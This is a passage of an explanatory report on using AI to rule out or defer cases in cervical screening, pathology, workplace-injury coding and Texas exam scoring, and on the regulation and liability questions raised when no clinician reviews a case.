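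A Chinese trial compared a third system with cytopathologists. *Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer* reports an area under the curve of 0.944 for the model, 0.959 for cytopathologists and 0.995 for cytopathologists with the model's help. This is one of the clearer cases of people and AI together doing better than either alone. However, the trial measured recognition of abnormal cytology, which is less demanding than finding biopsy-confirmed precancer.

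#### Proposals to leave slides unread

*The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, an earlier Chinese study of 0.7 million women, suggests that AI could further reduce human reading by excluding most women with normal slides. Cytologists in the study agreed with more than 99% of the model's normal results, but agreement is weak evidence of safety because a cytologist can miss the same cells as the model. In MAVARIC, manual reading alone missed 47 of the 707 CIN2+ cases.

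*Closing the Automation Gap* describes a system for HPV-positive women that reads dual-stained slides, on which a cell marked for two particular proteins is a sign of precancer. In three studies, it was as sensitive as manual reading of the same stain and more specific. The researchers see fully automatic use as one option. This could suit HPV-positive women better than FocalPoint's approach, because the software would decide the result for every slide instead of only the safest quarter, but nobody would check its results for errors.

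The older option remains on sale. BD still advertises FocalPoint's ability to leave up to 25% of slides unread.

### Reading tissue before or after the pathologist

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin, stained slices of tissue mounted on slides. Laboratories can scan these slides and run a model on the images. Missing a cancer has different consequences here than in screening, because a biopsy is usually the test that confirms or rules out a suspected cancer, and doctors may stop looking after a negative result.

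In pre-screening, a model sorts the slides before the pathologist sees them, and a laboratory could leave unread those it classifies as normal. In a second read, the model checks slides after the pathologist has made a diagnosis and raises an alert if its result differs, much like the safety net in mammography.

#### A second read of prostate biopsies

Software from Ibex Medical Analytics was one of the first to do this in routine care. It gives each prostate biopsy slide a score for the probability of cancer. On 100 consecutive cases from outside its training data, its area under the curve was 0.991. A pathology laboratory then used it to check all its prostate biopsies, with these results published in 2020:

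| | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients' cases checked | 941 |
| Slides checked | 11,429 |
| Alerts for possible cancer | 560 |
| Alerts for possible higher-grade cancer | 90 |
| Cancer alerts that led to more tissue cuts or stains | 51 |
| Of these, cases sent for a third opinion | 2 |

The evaluation, which Ibex funded, describes one cancer that the pathologist had missed and the software detected. Pathologists still had to read every slide, and the software added 560 cancer alerts, about one for every 20 slides. Nine in ten of these alerts led to no further cuts or stains.

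Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly a pathologist can dismiss an alert. At one minute each, 560 alerts would take a little over nine hours, which is a modest amount of time to spend finding a missed cancer. But only one such cancer was reported, so the rate at which the software finds them is very uncertain.

#### AI support during the reading

The Dutch CONFIDENT trials tested a third arrangement, in which pathologists use AI while they read. CONFIDENT-B covered sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that breast cancer is likely to reach. Pathologists look for small clusters of cancer cells and, if they see none, order an extra stain that makes such cells easier to find. The stain is expensive and slows the diagnosis.

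Targeted Oncology's *Less Money and Time for Sentinel Lymph Node Detection With AI* reports that the trial ran at University Medical Center Utrecht from September 2022 to May 2023, with five breast pathologists. They alternated every two weeks between working with and without the software. The trial was not randomised, but frequent switching reduces the risk that gradual changes distorted the comparison.

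*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases in sentinel lymph* (2024) reports that the pathologists were 32% less likely to use the extra stain when they had AI (relative risk 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.88). They also worked faster, and their sensitivity improved by up to 30%. The saving on stains was about €3,000, so whether a hospital saves any money could depend on the price of the software.

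For safety, every node that looked negative still had the extra stain. The saving must therefore have come from nodes with cancer, where the software helped pathologists see the cancer cells without the stain. Dropping the stain when neither the pathologist nor the software detects cancer could save far more, but the trial did not test this.

UMC Utrecht says its pathologists have since made the software part of their standard procedure. But Inside Precision Medicine's *AI Boosts Positive Lymph Node Detection in Breast Cancer* quotes a comment that it was then "unthinkable" for AI to diagnose cancer without any oversight.

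CONFIDENT-P applies the same two-week alternation to prostate biopsies at the same hospital. According to its ISRCTN entry, its main aim is also to reduce the use of extra stains while maintaining safety.

#### Ruling out normal colon biopsies

In *Screening of normal endoscopic large bowel biopsies with interpretable graph learning*, Graham, Minhas and colleagues (2023) developed a model called IGUANA to pre-screen colon biopsies by identifying the normal ones. About a third of these biopsies are normal, yet patients can wait two to three weeks for the result.

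IGUANA outlines the glands in the tissue and measures 25 features of each, such as its shape and the density of inflammatory cells around it. It then links neighbouring glands in a network and uses that network to classify the whole slide. A coloured map shows the pathologist which glands led it to classify a slide as abnormal.

The team trained and tested IGUANA on 5,054 stored slides from Coventry, then tested it on 1,537 slides from three other sites. The area under the curve was 0.98 in Coventry and averaged 0.97 elsewhere. The share of slides it could remove varied much more:

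| Site | Slides removed at 99% sensitivity | Slides removed at 97% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Coventry | 32% | 44% |
| South Warwickshire | 31% | 46% |
| East Suffolk and North Essex | 17% | 30% |
| A laboratory in Portugal | 13% | 19% |

Some of this variation arises because the sites had different shares of normal slides. In routine work, where about a third are normal, the Coventry results imply the following for every 10,000 slides:

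| | Normal slides removed | Abnormal slides removed | Abnormal share of those removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% sensitivity | About 1,800 | About 67 | 1 in 28 |
| 97% sensitivity | About 2,620 | About 200 | 1 in 14 |

The stricter threshold removes 27 normal slides for each abnormal one. Relaxing it removes only about six more normal slides for each additional abnormal slide it misses. Graham and colleagues consider 99% a reasonable target because pathologists often disagree about conditions such as mild inflammation. Their reason is much less reassuring if the missed slides show cancer rather than mild inflammation.

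Even at 99% sensitivity, the effect on a whole laboratory would be small. Colon biopsies make up about 10% of requests to NHS pathology laboratories, so removing 19% of them would reduce the total by about 2%.

### Why second reads are easier to introduce

A laboratory can add a second read by software with little risk because the pathologist has already read the slide. If the model misses a cancer, the patient is no worse off than without the second read, unless pathologists have become less careful because they expect the software to catch their mistakes. If it raises a false alarm, the pathologist spends a few more minutes on the case or orders an extra stain. But a second read cannot reduce the number of slides that pathologists read.

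Pre-screening can reduce that number only if the laboratory accepts that some slides will never get a full reading. If a pathologist looks at every slide the model calls normal, most of the saving disappears. The model could still put urgent cases first, which would shorten the wait for some patients without reducing the total work. England's rapid review was a compromise that kept some of the saving, but it gave little protection against the most serious misses in MAVARIC.

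A laboratory can use a period of second reads to find out whether pre-screening would be safe. During this period, pathologists diagnose every case without the model, so the laboratory can count how many of the cancers they found had a low score from the model. It would need thousands of cancers to be confident that the model rarely misses one.

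## Deferral in document review, coding and exam marking

Services that classify documents or mark exams can check a model's decisions more easily than a hospital can, because a trained person can read the case again. For several years, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has used deferral to classify reports of workplace injuries, and the Texas Education Agency has used it to score written exam answers.

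### Coding reports of workplace injuries

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects about 300,000 short descriptions of injuries from employers each year (Measure, 2017, *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*). One describes a nurse who strained their lower back while trying to catch a patient. BLS gives each description six codes, for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, and the main and secondary sources of harm. Until 2014, staff assigned all the codes.

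The model now estimates a probability for every possible code. BLS accepts the most likely code if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise a person chooses the code. This happens separately for each of the six codes, so a person may code the event in a case where the model has coded the occupation.

Bureau of Labor Statistics staff choose the threshold by trying different values on cases with known answers. For each value, they combine the model's codes above the threshold with human codes below it, then keep the value that gives the best overall quality. CoDoC's developers used clinicians' past decisions and confirmed outcomes in much the same way.

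To establish the right answers, three experts in different regions independently recoded each of 1,000 cases without seeing the original codes, and national staff settled their disagreements. On average, two experts agreed 70.4% of the time, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time if their mistakes rarely coincided. Some disagreements are unavoidable, because a job title such as "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupation codes. Measure cites earlier research suggesting that models could code at or above human accuracy, but adds that the models still made many errors.

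The share of codes that the model assigned rose quickly, with two setbacks. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025), and the last column is a simple average.

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Event | Average of all six codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 14% | 42% |
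| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 73% | 85% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 66% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 81% | 81% |

The first setback was deliberate, as Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) staff chose in 2020 to code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" themselves, whatever the model's confidence, because the illness was new and common. BLS then added these cases to the training data and let the model code such cases again. The keyword rule was a sensible precaution because a model's confidence score can be misleading for kinds of cases missing from its training data.

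The second setback coincided with a new classification of injuries in 2023. The model's share fell for the five codes that use this classification but rose for occupation, which uses a different one. This suggests the new classification caused the fall, although BLS does not give a reason.

In a highly automated service, a small drop in the model's share of the work can mean much more work for staff. When the model's average share fell from 92% to 81%, the staff's share more than doubled, from 8% to 19%.

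BLS advises holding back a sample of cases and continuing to reassess the model in case of unexpected changes. These checks matter because the codes are used for national statistics, not for decisions about the injured worker, who is unlikely to notice a mistake. A few scattered errors do little harm, but a model that repeatedly miscoded one kind of accident could distort the statistics without anyone complaining.

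### How Texas scores written answers

Texas redesigned its student tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), in 2023, and the new version has six to seven times as many written questions. That December, the state began scoring the answers with software. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the number of temporary human scorers would fall from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000. The Austin Chronicle instead put the fall at almost 10,000, from about 15,000, and reported a net saving of about $9.8 million.

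Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the system handled 9.69 million answers in reading and English tests. The scoring engine, made by the company Cambium Assessment, scored every answer. People then scored 28.2% of them, and their scores replaced the engine's. The answers reached people in three ways:

- The system sent about 10% at random, to check both the engine and the human scorers.
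- It sent answers with unusual features, such as many unfamiliar words, to expert scorers.
- It sent answers on which the engine had low confidence, meaning those below the 10th percentile.

The confidence value comes from a separate statistical model, which estimates how likely the engine's score is to match the final human score. A few days after testing closed, Cambium reprogrammed the engine using a sample of that spring's answers and rescored every answer with the new version. An answer went to a person if the confidence value was low for either version's score, so the third group made up about 16% of all answers rather than 10%.

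A percentile cut-off mainly controls the workload. The agency recalculates the percentiles when it reprograms the engine, so about a tenth of answers fall below the cut-off each time, however accurate the engine is. BLS uses a probability cut-off instead, so the number of cases left for people can rise when the model becomes less certain.

The human scorers do not see the engine's score, which avoids the automation bias found among radiologists.

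### Errors before and after automation

The report measures exact agreement, the share of answers that received the same score twice. On average, across 16 short-answer questions worth one or two points each, the results were:

| | Two people agreed | Engine and person agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% |

The engine agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, except on answers where it had low confidence. Those answers were also harder for people, just as the Dutch radiologists made more mistakes on mammograms where the model was uncertain.

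These figures can be used to compare scoring before and after automation. Take 10,000 short answers that need a proper reading. At the 2024 rates, the engine would have low confidence on about 1,900 of them. Assuming that the random sample contained the same mix, the number of scores that a human scorer would disagree with is roughly:

| Who scores the answers | 8,100 confident answers | 1,900 low-confidence answers | All 10,000 |
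|---|---|---|---|
| People only, as before | 1,120 | 400 | 1,520 |
| Engine only | 770 | 520 | 1,290 |
| Engine for confident answers, people for the rest | 770 | 400 | 1,170 |

On this measure, the combination does better than people or the engine alone, and produces about 23% fewer disagreements than human scoring. The real system would do slightly worse, because people also replace the engine's scores on the random sample.

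The comparison somewhat favours the engine. When two people read the same answer and disagreed, an expert settled the score, and the engine was compared with that more reliable score. Cambium had also used part of the random sample to reprogram the engine. Agreement was similar, at 87.8%, on answers not used in the reprogramming, but two people had already agreed on the scores for most of these. The figures are good evidence that the engine scores short answers about as consistently as a person, but weaker evidence that it scores them better.

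Essays are harder to score consistently. They earn up to six points for ideas and up to four for conventions such as grammar. In the random sample, the engine's score for ideas matched the human score on 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the question, and differed by two or more points on 7% to 13%. Human scorers each give up to three points for ideas, and two scorers gave the same number on only 60% to 69% of essays.

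#### Automatic zeros

Some answers receive a zero without a person reading them. They include blank answers, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays in which at least 80% of the text matches the passage or instructions. About 10% of essays, or 320,000, received an automatic zero in spring 2024. The share was about 16% among third-graders.

The random check appears to leave out essays that were automatically given a zero. People checked 8.5% of third-grade essays at random, which is almost exactly a tenth of those that remained after the automatic zeros. Most of the zeros are probably right, since an eight-word essay is unlikely to earn points. But the rule for copied text could give a zero to a student who quotes heavily, and having people check a small random sample of the zeros would show how often this happens.

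### Complaints and rescoring

School districts complained soon after the change. Dallas's superintendent told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of students, depending on the grade, were scoring zero on written answers. State officials cited other causes, including the large number of students retaking the exam in that first round.

The spring 2024 data partly support the state. Human markers gave zero for ideas to between 21% and 47% of the essays in the random sample, and the engine gave fewer zeros than they did on each of the eight essay questions. Its average mark for ideas was also higher than theirs on seven of the eight. The high number of zeros may therefore be due more to the scoring rules than to the engine. However, these figures exclude the automatic zeros and come from a later round than the one that prompted the first complaints.

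Districts can ask for a person to rescore a test, but pay $50 if the score does not change. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), a republished Texas Tribune article, reports the number of requests about reading tests:

| Spring | Rescoring requests |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 |
| 2025 | 21,620 |
| 2026 | 64,489 |

In 2026 the reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, or about one for every five requests. That is not the engine's error rate, because districts choose the tests they think deserve more points. They have no reason to report a score that is too high, so the reviews find only scores that are too low, while a random sample would find errors in both directions.

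The engine had originally scored 58% of the tests whose scores rose, and people had scored the other 42%. Since the engine alone scores roughly 70% of answers, human scores were overrepresented among the corrections. This suggests that returning to human scoring would not end the disputes. It does not show that people are worse at scoring, because the system sends them harder answers.

Rescoring results vary between districts. According to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), one district near San Antonio sent 597 tests for rescoring and had 144 scores changed, while another sent 60 and had three students moved up to a higher performance level. The teachers' association ATPE reported in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right* (2025) that 85% of the third-grade tests Dallas submitted received higher scores, compared with 35%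 across all grades. An average across all grades can hide a problem in one of them, but these figures cannot show how common the problem is because districts choose which tests to submit.

#### Human review near a grade boundary

In the 2025–26 school year, Texas began automatically sending students' essays to a person for free rescoring if their reading score was one point below the next performance level. In Northside, a large San Antonio district, this affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8.

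The confidence rule sends a person the answers that the engine is most likely to have scored wrongly, and the new rule adds those where one more point would change the student's result. An engine can be fairly confident about an essay and still be a point out, and at a boundary that point may decide whether a student passes. The new rule does not check students just above a boundary, so it can correct only scores that are too low. One district responded by requesting rescores for students who were two points short.

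The consequences can extend to whole schools, because the state rates them partly on these results and can take over districts with repeated low ratings. Dallas estimated that the automatic and requested rescores together raised the ratings of five schools in 2026. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reported that six schools rose by a letter grade after an earlier appeal by Arlington.

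The engine was still in use in spring 2026. From the 2027–28 school year, the state will replace STAAR with three shorter tests whose questions adapt to each student's answers, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026). Cambium programs the engine separately for each question. If adaptive tests spread students across more questions, Cambium could have fewer human-scored answers per question for programming and checking the engine.

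### Why these services are easier to check than screening

The Texas system checks more than 900,000 randomly chosen answers in one spring. In the worked example, a person would disagree with about 9.5% of the engine's confident scores, so they would find ten disagreements by reading about 105 such answers. By comparison, finding ten missed cancers among ruled-out mammograms could take 20,000 readings.

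The check is also quick, because another scorer can read an essay while testing is still under way. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers if the engine's scores do not match human scores closely enough. In screening, by contrast, an interval cancer may take years to appear, and a hospital may never hear again from a patient discharged after an AI assessment.

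However, a human score is a weaker reference standard than a biopsy. If a human marker and the engine both give an unusual but good essay the same low score, the audit will count that score as correct. BLS reduces this problem by having three experts code each test case, but that is too slow for routine checks on a large share of cases.

Most of the errors can also be reversed. BLS can correct a code before it publishes its statistics, and Texas completes rescoring before it releases school ratings in August. But the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that new scores arrive weeks after the school year ends. By then, a student wrongly given a failing score may have expected to take a remedial class or miss out on school sports.

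David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that he worries most about monitoring over time, because "people stop checking". The random check costs money every year, and paying for it may seem harder to justify the longer the engine performs well.

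## Regulation and liability when no clinician sees the case

When a clinician reads every case, the law can treat a model as a tool behind the clinician's decision. If the model closes a case alone, nobody has made that decision, and several bodies of law written for human readers apply at once. Device law controls what a company may sell and for what purpose, while other laws control who may interpret an X-ray and who compensates an injured patient. A product can therefore be legal to sell in a country where hospitals may not use it without a radiologist.

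### Device classes in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves, but devices in higher classes need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether devices comply with the law.

MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) explains that Rule 11 of the regulation normally puts software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The software moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The class depends on the possible harm, and the rule does not mention whether a clinician checks the output. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) also uses a single term, "direct diagnosis",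 for both a device that makes the diagnosis by itself and one that gives decisive information for it.

The rule leaves room for interpretation. DERM, the skin cancer software, has a class III certificate, according to NICE. ChestLink received a class IIb certificate in March 2022, according to DOTmed's *Oxipit awarded CE mark for first autonomous AI medical imaging application* (2022). Both can close cases without a clinician, and a missed abnormality on a chest X-ray can be as deadly as a missed melanoma.

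Laboratory tests come under a separate regulation with classes A to D. MDCG places software that labels cervical smears as normal or suspicious in class C, the second highest.

A certificate covers only the purpose the manufacturer declared. Two hospitals could run the same mammography model at the same threshold, one to help radiologists and the other to rule out cases, and the certificate might cover only the first use.

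#### A proposal to make the class depend on the clinician

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11, under which the class would depend partly on whether software "drives" or merely "informs" a patient's care. COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging companies, objected in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) that manufacturers could choose the lower class by choosing the milder word. It proposed using oversight by a healthcare professional instead:

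| | Risk of death or irreversible harm | Risk of serious harm | Less serious conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
| Professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

This would make the law distinguish between AI that advises and AI that decides. A model that helps radiologists find breast cancer would be in class IIa, while the same model used for rule-out would be in class III. The change would also lower the class of many products that COCIR's members sell.

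But "oversight" is itself ambiguous. COCIR counts review of each output by a professional before anyone acts on it, but also mentions a professional monitoring the device's performance over time. A radiologist who checks a rule-out system's weekly figures is monitoring its performance without seeing any of the mammograms it excludes. Unless the law specified which kind of oversight counts, a manufacturer could claim the lower class for a product that closes cases on its own.

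The proposal was still with the Council of the EU in November 2026, according to BILL's automated legislative tracker, *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems. Medical AI that a notified body must assess automatically counts as high-risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, so the duty will cover nearly all the European products in the earlier sections.

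The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems in listed fields, including education, from 2 December 2027.

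Industry groups had asked for medical devices to be governed only by device law, but the legislators refused. The Commission can still set aside AI Act requirements that duplicate those in other laws, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The proposed revision of the device rules would go further and make them the main rules for medical AI, so the rules that apply in 2028 could differ from the current text.

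The text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The text does not require a person to look at every case. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy, which implies that some autonomy is acceptable.

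The article does require people to check each result from one kind of system, software that identifies a person remotely, for example from a face on camera. At least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The legislators therefore could have required human readers for medical devices, but did not.

On this reading, a rule-out system could comply if staff monitored its scores, checked samples of excluded cases and could switch it off. The opposing argument rests on the power to override the output "in any particular situation". People can override a result only if they know there is something to question, and in rule-out no one looks at the case. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much weight to give that phrase.

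### Who must evaluate an X-ray

X-rays expose patients to radiation, and a separate set of laws governs that exposure. The EU's basic safety standards, Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom, require a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for each medical exposure. A practitioner is a doctor, dentist or other health professional entitled under national rules to take that responsibility, which includes clinical evaluation of the outcome.

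The directive does not say that the practitioner must personally look at every image, so countries can differ on whether a practitioner may rely on software. A device certificate does not settle that question, because it covers only the product.

Britain implemented the directive in the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 and kept them after leaving the EU. Employers must ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each exposure. Nash and colleagues, writing about chest X-rays in 2026, concluded that an AI report alone does not meet this requirement.

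These laws do not cover photographs of the skin or retina, or slides of cells, because none involves radiation. This largely explains why an NHS service can discharge a patient with a suspicious mole on DERM's result, but a hospital cannot close a healthy person's chest X-ray in the same way.

### Breast screening and device regulation in Britain

English breast screening has a stricter rule: the programme's guidance requires two human readers for every mammogram. EDITH, the large trial of AI in British screening, allows a single human reader in some groups but does not remove both readers in any. The two-reader requirement is programme policy, so the programme could relax it if the trial's results were good. Removing the last reader would probably also require a change to the radiation regulations.

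The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. It accepts European certificates, which is how DERM reached the NHS. NICE's conditional recommendation, HTE24, concerns the use of the software rather than its approval for sale.

The MHRA is reconsidering how it regulates AI. In 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test how existing rules work for difficult products. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which began collecting evidence that December. One of the commission's questions was how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, healthcare organisations and individual clinicians.

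Since June 2025, British law has also required manufacturers to monitor their devices more actively and report serious incidents faster. These duties are harder to fulfil for rule-out, because a missed cancer can't be reported until someone discovers it, perhaps years later.

### Triage devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a category for radiology triage software since 2018. Under section 892.2080 of the federal device regulations, which defines the category, such software does not remove cases from the reading queue. It can move a suspicious mammogram to the top of the list, which shortens the wait for some patients, but a radiologist still reads every mammogram.

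New mammography products are still entering this category. Innolitics' *MammoSightAI* (2026) records a clearance on 4 May 2026, and Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Platform for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, describes another product that alerts radiologists to scans they may want to read sooner. Clairity Breast instead estimates a woman's five-year risk of cancer from her mammogram, and clinicians should consider the result only after the radiologist has finished the reading, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears first AI tool for breast cancer risk prediction*.

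#### How retinal devices got permission to decide

The FDA does not require a specialist to see every case. In 1998 it let laboratories leave some cervical smears unread, and in 2018 it authorised IDx-DR to decide which patients with diabetes need an eye specialist.

IDx-DR used the De Novo route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. The company had set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity for its prospective trial, and the device exceeded both.

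The decision created a new class II category, retinal diagnostic software. Later products, such as EyeArt in 2020, could use the simpler 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The first device of a kind therefore has the hardest route to market, and its authorization makes the process easier for competitors.

A De Novo authorisation can also keep the clinician in charge. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* describes neuropacs, software that helps distinguish Parkinson's disease from similar conditions on brain scans. The FDA specified that it cannot be used alone and that clinicians must rule out other causes.

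#### Why mammograms are harder

A company that wanted to sell rule-out for mammograms would have to move out of the triage category and show that leaving examinations unread is safe. Federal rules under the Mammography Quality Standards Act would also be an obstacle, because they require a report of every examination that names the physician who interpreted it, and no physician interprets an excluded mammogram.

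In February 2026 Bernstein and colleagues wrote that rule-out would need significant changes in policy and regulation before it could enter clinical practice. Researchers have also not yet agreed on how to judge a rule-out device. Fan and colleagues had proposed calculating its expected utility, which means assigning a value to each possible outcome, such as a cancer found or a healthy woman recalled, and weighting it by its probability. Bernstein and colleagues object that these values are difficult to define and justify, and prefer to count the additional cancers missed.

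Some in the industry want less regulation of radiology AI in general. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a request to exempt diagnostic software from 510(k) premarket notification. An exemption would let companies sell triage products without this review, but would not by itself permit the products to take cases out of the queue.

### Who pays for one missed cancer

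Suppose in 2030 a screening programme in an EU country uses a certified rule-out product. The model gives a woman's mammogram a low score, and she receives a letter saying the result is normal. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, and radiologists who look back at the mammogram can see the tumour.

A woman suing over a cancer in an examination the system excluded would first have to show that the missing human reader made a difference. In the Mirai data, radiologists had caught just over 60% of the excluded cancers, whether the threshold ruled out 36% or 75% of examinations. A court that asks what would probably have happened might therefore accept that a radiologist would have recalled her, but the defendants could point to the roughly 40% that radiologists missed. She would also have to show that the delay worsened her health.

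#### The manufacturer

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It states that software is a product. A manufacturer is liable for injury caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless.

A missed cancer does not by itself prove a defect. If the model misses 2% of cancers, as the manufacturer stated, the product may be as safe as people are entitled to expect. The woman's case would be much stronger if the model had missed more than that at her hospital, for instance because a scanner upgrade had lowered its scores. The manufacturer can be liable for faults that appear after the sale if an update under its control caused them, or if they arose because it did not supply a safety update that it could have supplied.

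A patient could hardly discover any of this alone. If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as validation results and logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

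British law is less clear. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes producers liable without fault, but it was not written with downloadable software in mind, and lawyers disagree about whether such software counts as a product.

#### The hospital

The directive does not cover medical services, so a claim against the hospital would depend on national law and usually require proof of negligence. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

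The woman might argue that the hospital had not tested the model on its own patients, had ignored a change in scores after an upgrade, or had used the product for something its certificate did not cover. The Scottish and London studies of mammography models would help her, because they make it hard for a hospital to claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

The hospital and the manufacturer could blame each other for cancers missed because of the threshold. If the hospital chose a higher threshold so that clinicians read fewer cases, the manufacturer would say that the hospital had chosen to miss more cancers. A hospital that used the threshold the manufacturer recommended would say that it had followed instructions.

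#### The clinician

If no radiologist read a woman's mammogram, an expert witness has no reading to criticise. She could still sue the radiologist who led the decision to adopt the system, arguing that the evidence for it was too weak or the monitoring inadequate. In public services, the employer would normally pay any damages.

A clinician who signs reports without looking at the images is in a worse position, because patients can blame the clinician for a decision that the software in effect made. Radiologists who sign reports like ChestLink's in Vilnius would be in this position if their signatures became a formality.

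#### Manufacturers that accept liability

Since 2019, the American Medical Association's policy has been that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses and carry insurance. The company behind IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it does so. The company argues that a primary care doctor who cannot interpret a retinal photograph should not be liable for a diagnosis the device made.

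This promise is easier to make for a device with one narrow task. The promise does not settle who is responsible if staff photograph the wrong patient, if the patient never attends the specialist appointment, or if the photograph also shows a tumour that the device was not designed to report.

### How mock jurors judge radiologists who disagree with AI

Michael Bernstein, who led the work on rule-out thresholds, also led an experiment on blame, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and whom the patient was suing. The researchers randomly varied what the participants learned about AI. The approximate shares who sided with the patient were:

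| What participants learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI model had been right, but were little more lenient when it had made the same mistake. They were more lenient when told how often the model was wrong. The participants read short descriptions and did not hear witnesses or deliberate, so the percentages are a weak guide to actual verdicts. In many countries, including England, judges decide such cases without a jury.

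The result still matters for workflows that keep a human reader. In PRAIM, every safety-net alert that a radiologist rejected left a record that a lawyer could use if the woman later turned out to have cancer. Radiologists who fear this may recall more women whom they believe to be healthy, which would use up some of the time that AI saves. Rule-out removes this risk for the radiologist, but the experiment did not test how jurors would treat a hospital that had no human reader at all.

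### Should the law require a human reader?

Supporters of requiring a human reader can point to errors that software makes and people avoid. At the same sensitivity, the AI tool in the second Danish chest X-ray study had about twice as many critical misses as the radiology reports. Readers can also notice problems outside the software's task, and their readings help a service check whether the model has deteriorated. And patients know that a professional has taken responsibility for their result.

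The reading time needed for that protection varies greatly. In AITIC, the Spanish rule-out trial, double reading of the examinations that the AI workflow would have excluded found 11 cancers and took about 3,600 reads per cancer, or 60 hours at one minute per read. Double reading of the remaining examinations took about 120 reads, or two hours, per cancer found. A rule that required only one reader would take less time but protect less. In 10 of the 11 cases, only one of the two radiologists had detected the cancer, so a single reader would on average have found about six.

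For skin cancer referrals, a second read is better value, at least in theory. If 60 of 1,000 patients had cancer, and DERM had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 42%, it would propose to discharge about 398 patients, including three with cancer. A second read of all 398 at £17 each would cost about £6,800. If it raised sensitivity to 98%, as NICE's assessors estimated, it would find about two more cancers, at roughly £3,800 each. Further care for healthy patients whom the second reader sent on would add to that cost. But in Birmingham and West Suffolk, the second read found no cancers among the patients whom the newer version of DERM proposed to discharge.

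Opponents of a mandatory reader also doubt that the reader would check each case carefully. Someone who sees thousands of normal results, each already labelled normal, may come to approve them automatically. PRAIM's radiologists read examinations tagged as normal much faster than other examinations. This may be a sensible use of their time, but it may also be too fast to find the rare cancer the model has missed.

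Article 14 requires manufacturers to help users stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough, since system design and working conditions also cause the bias. A radiologist with 100 mammograms still to read may understand an on-screen warning about the bias and follow the model anyway.

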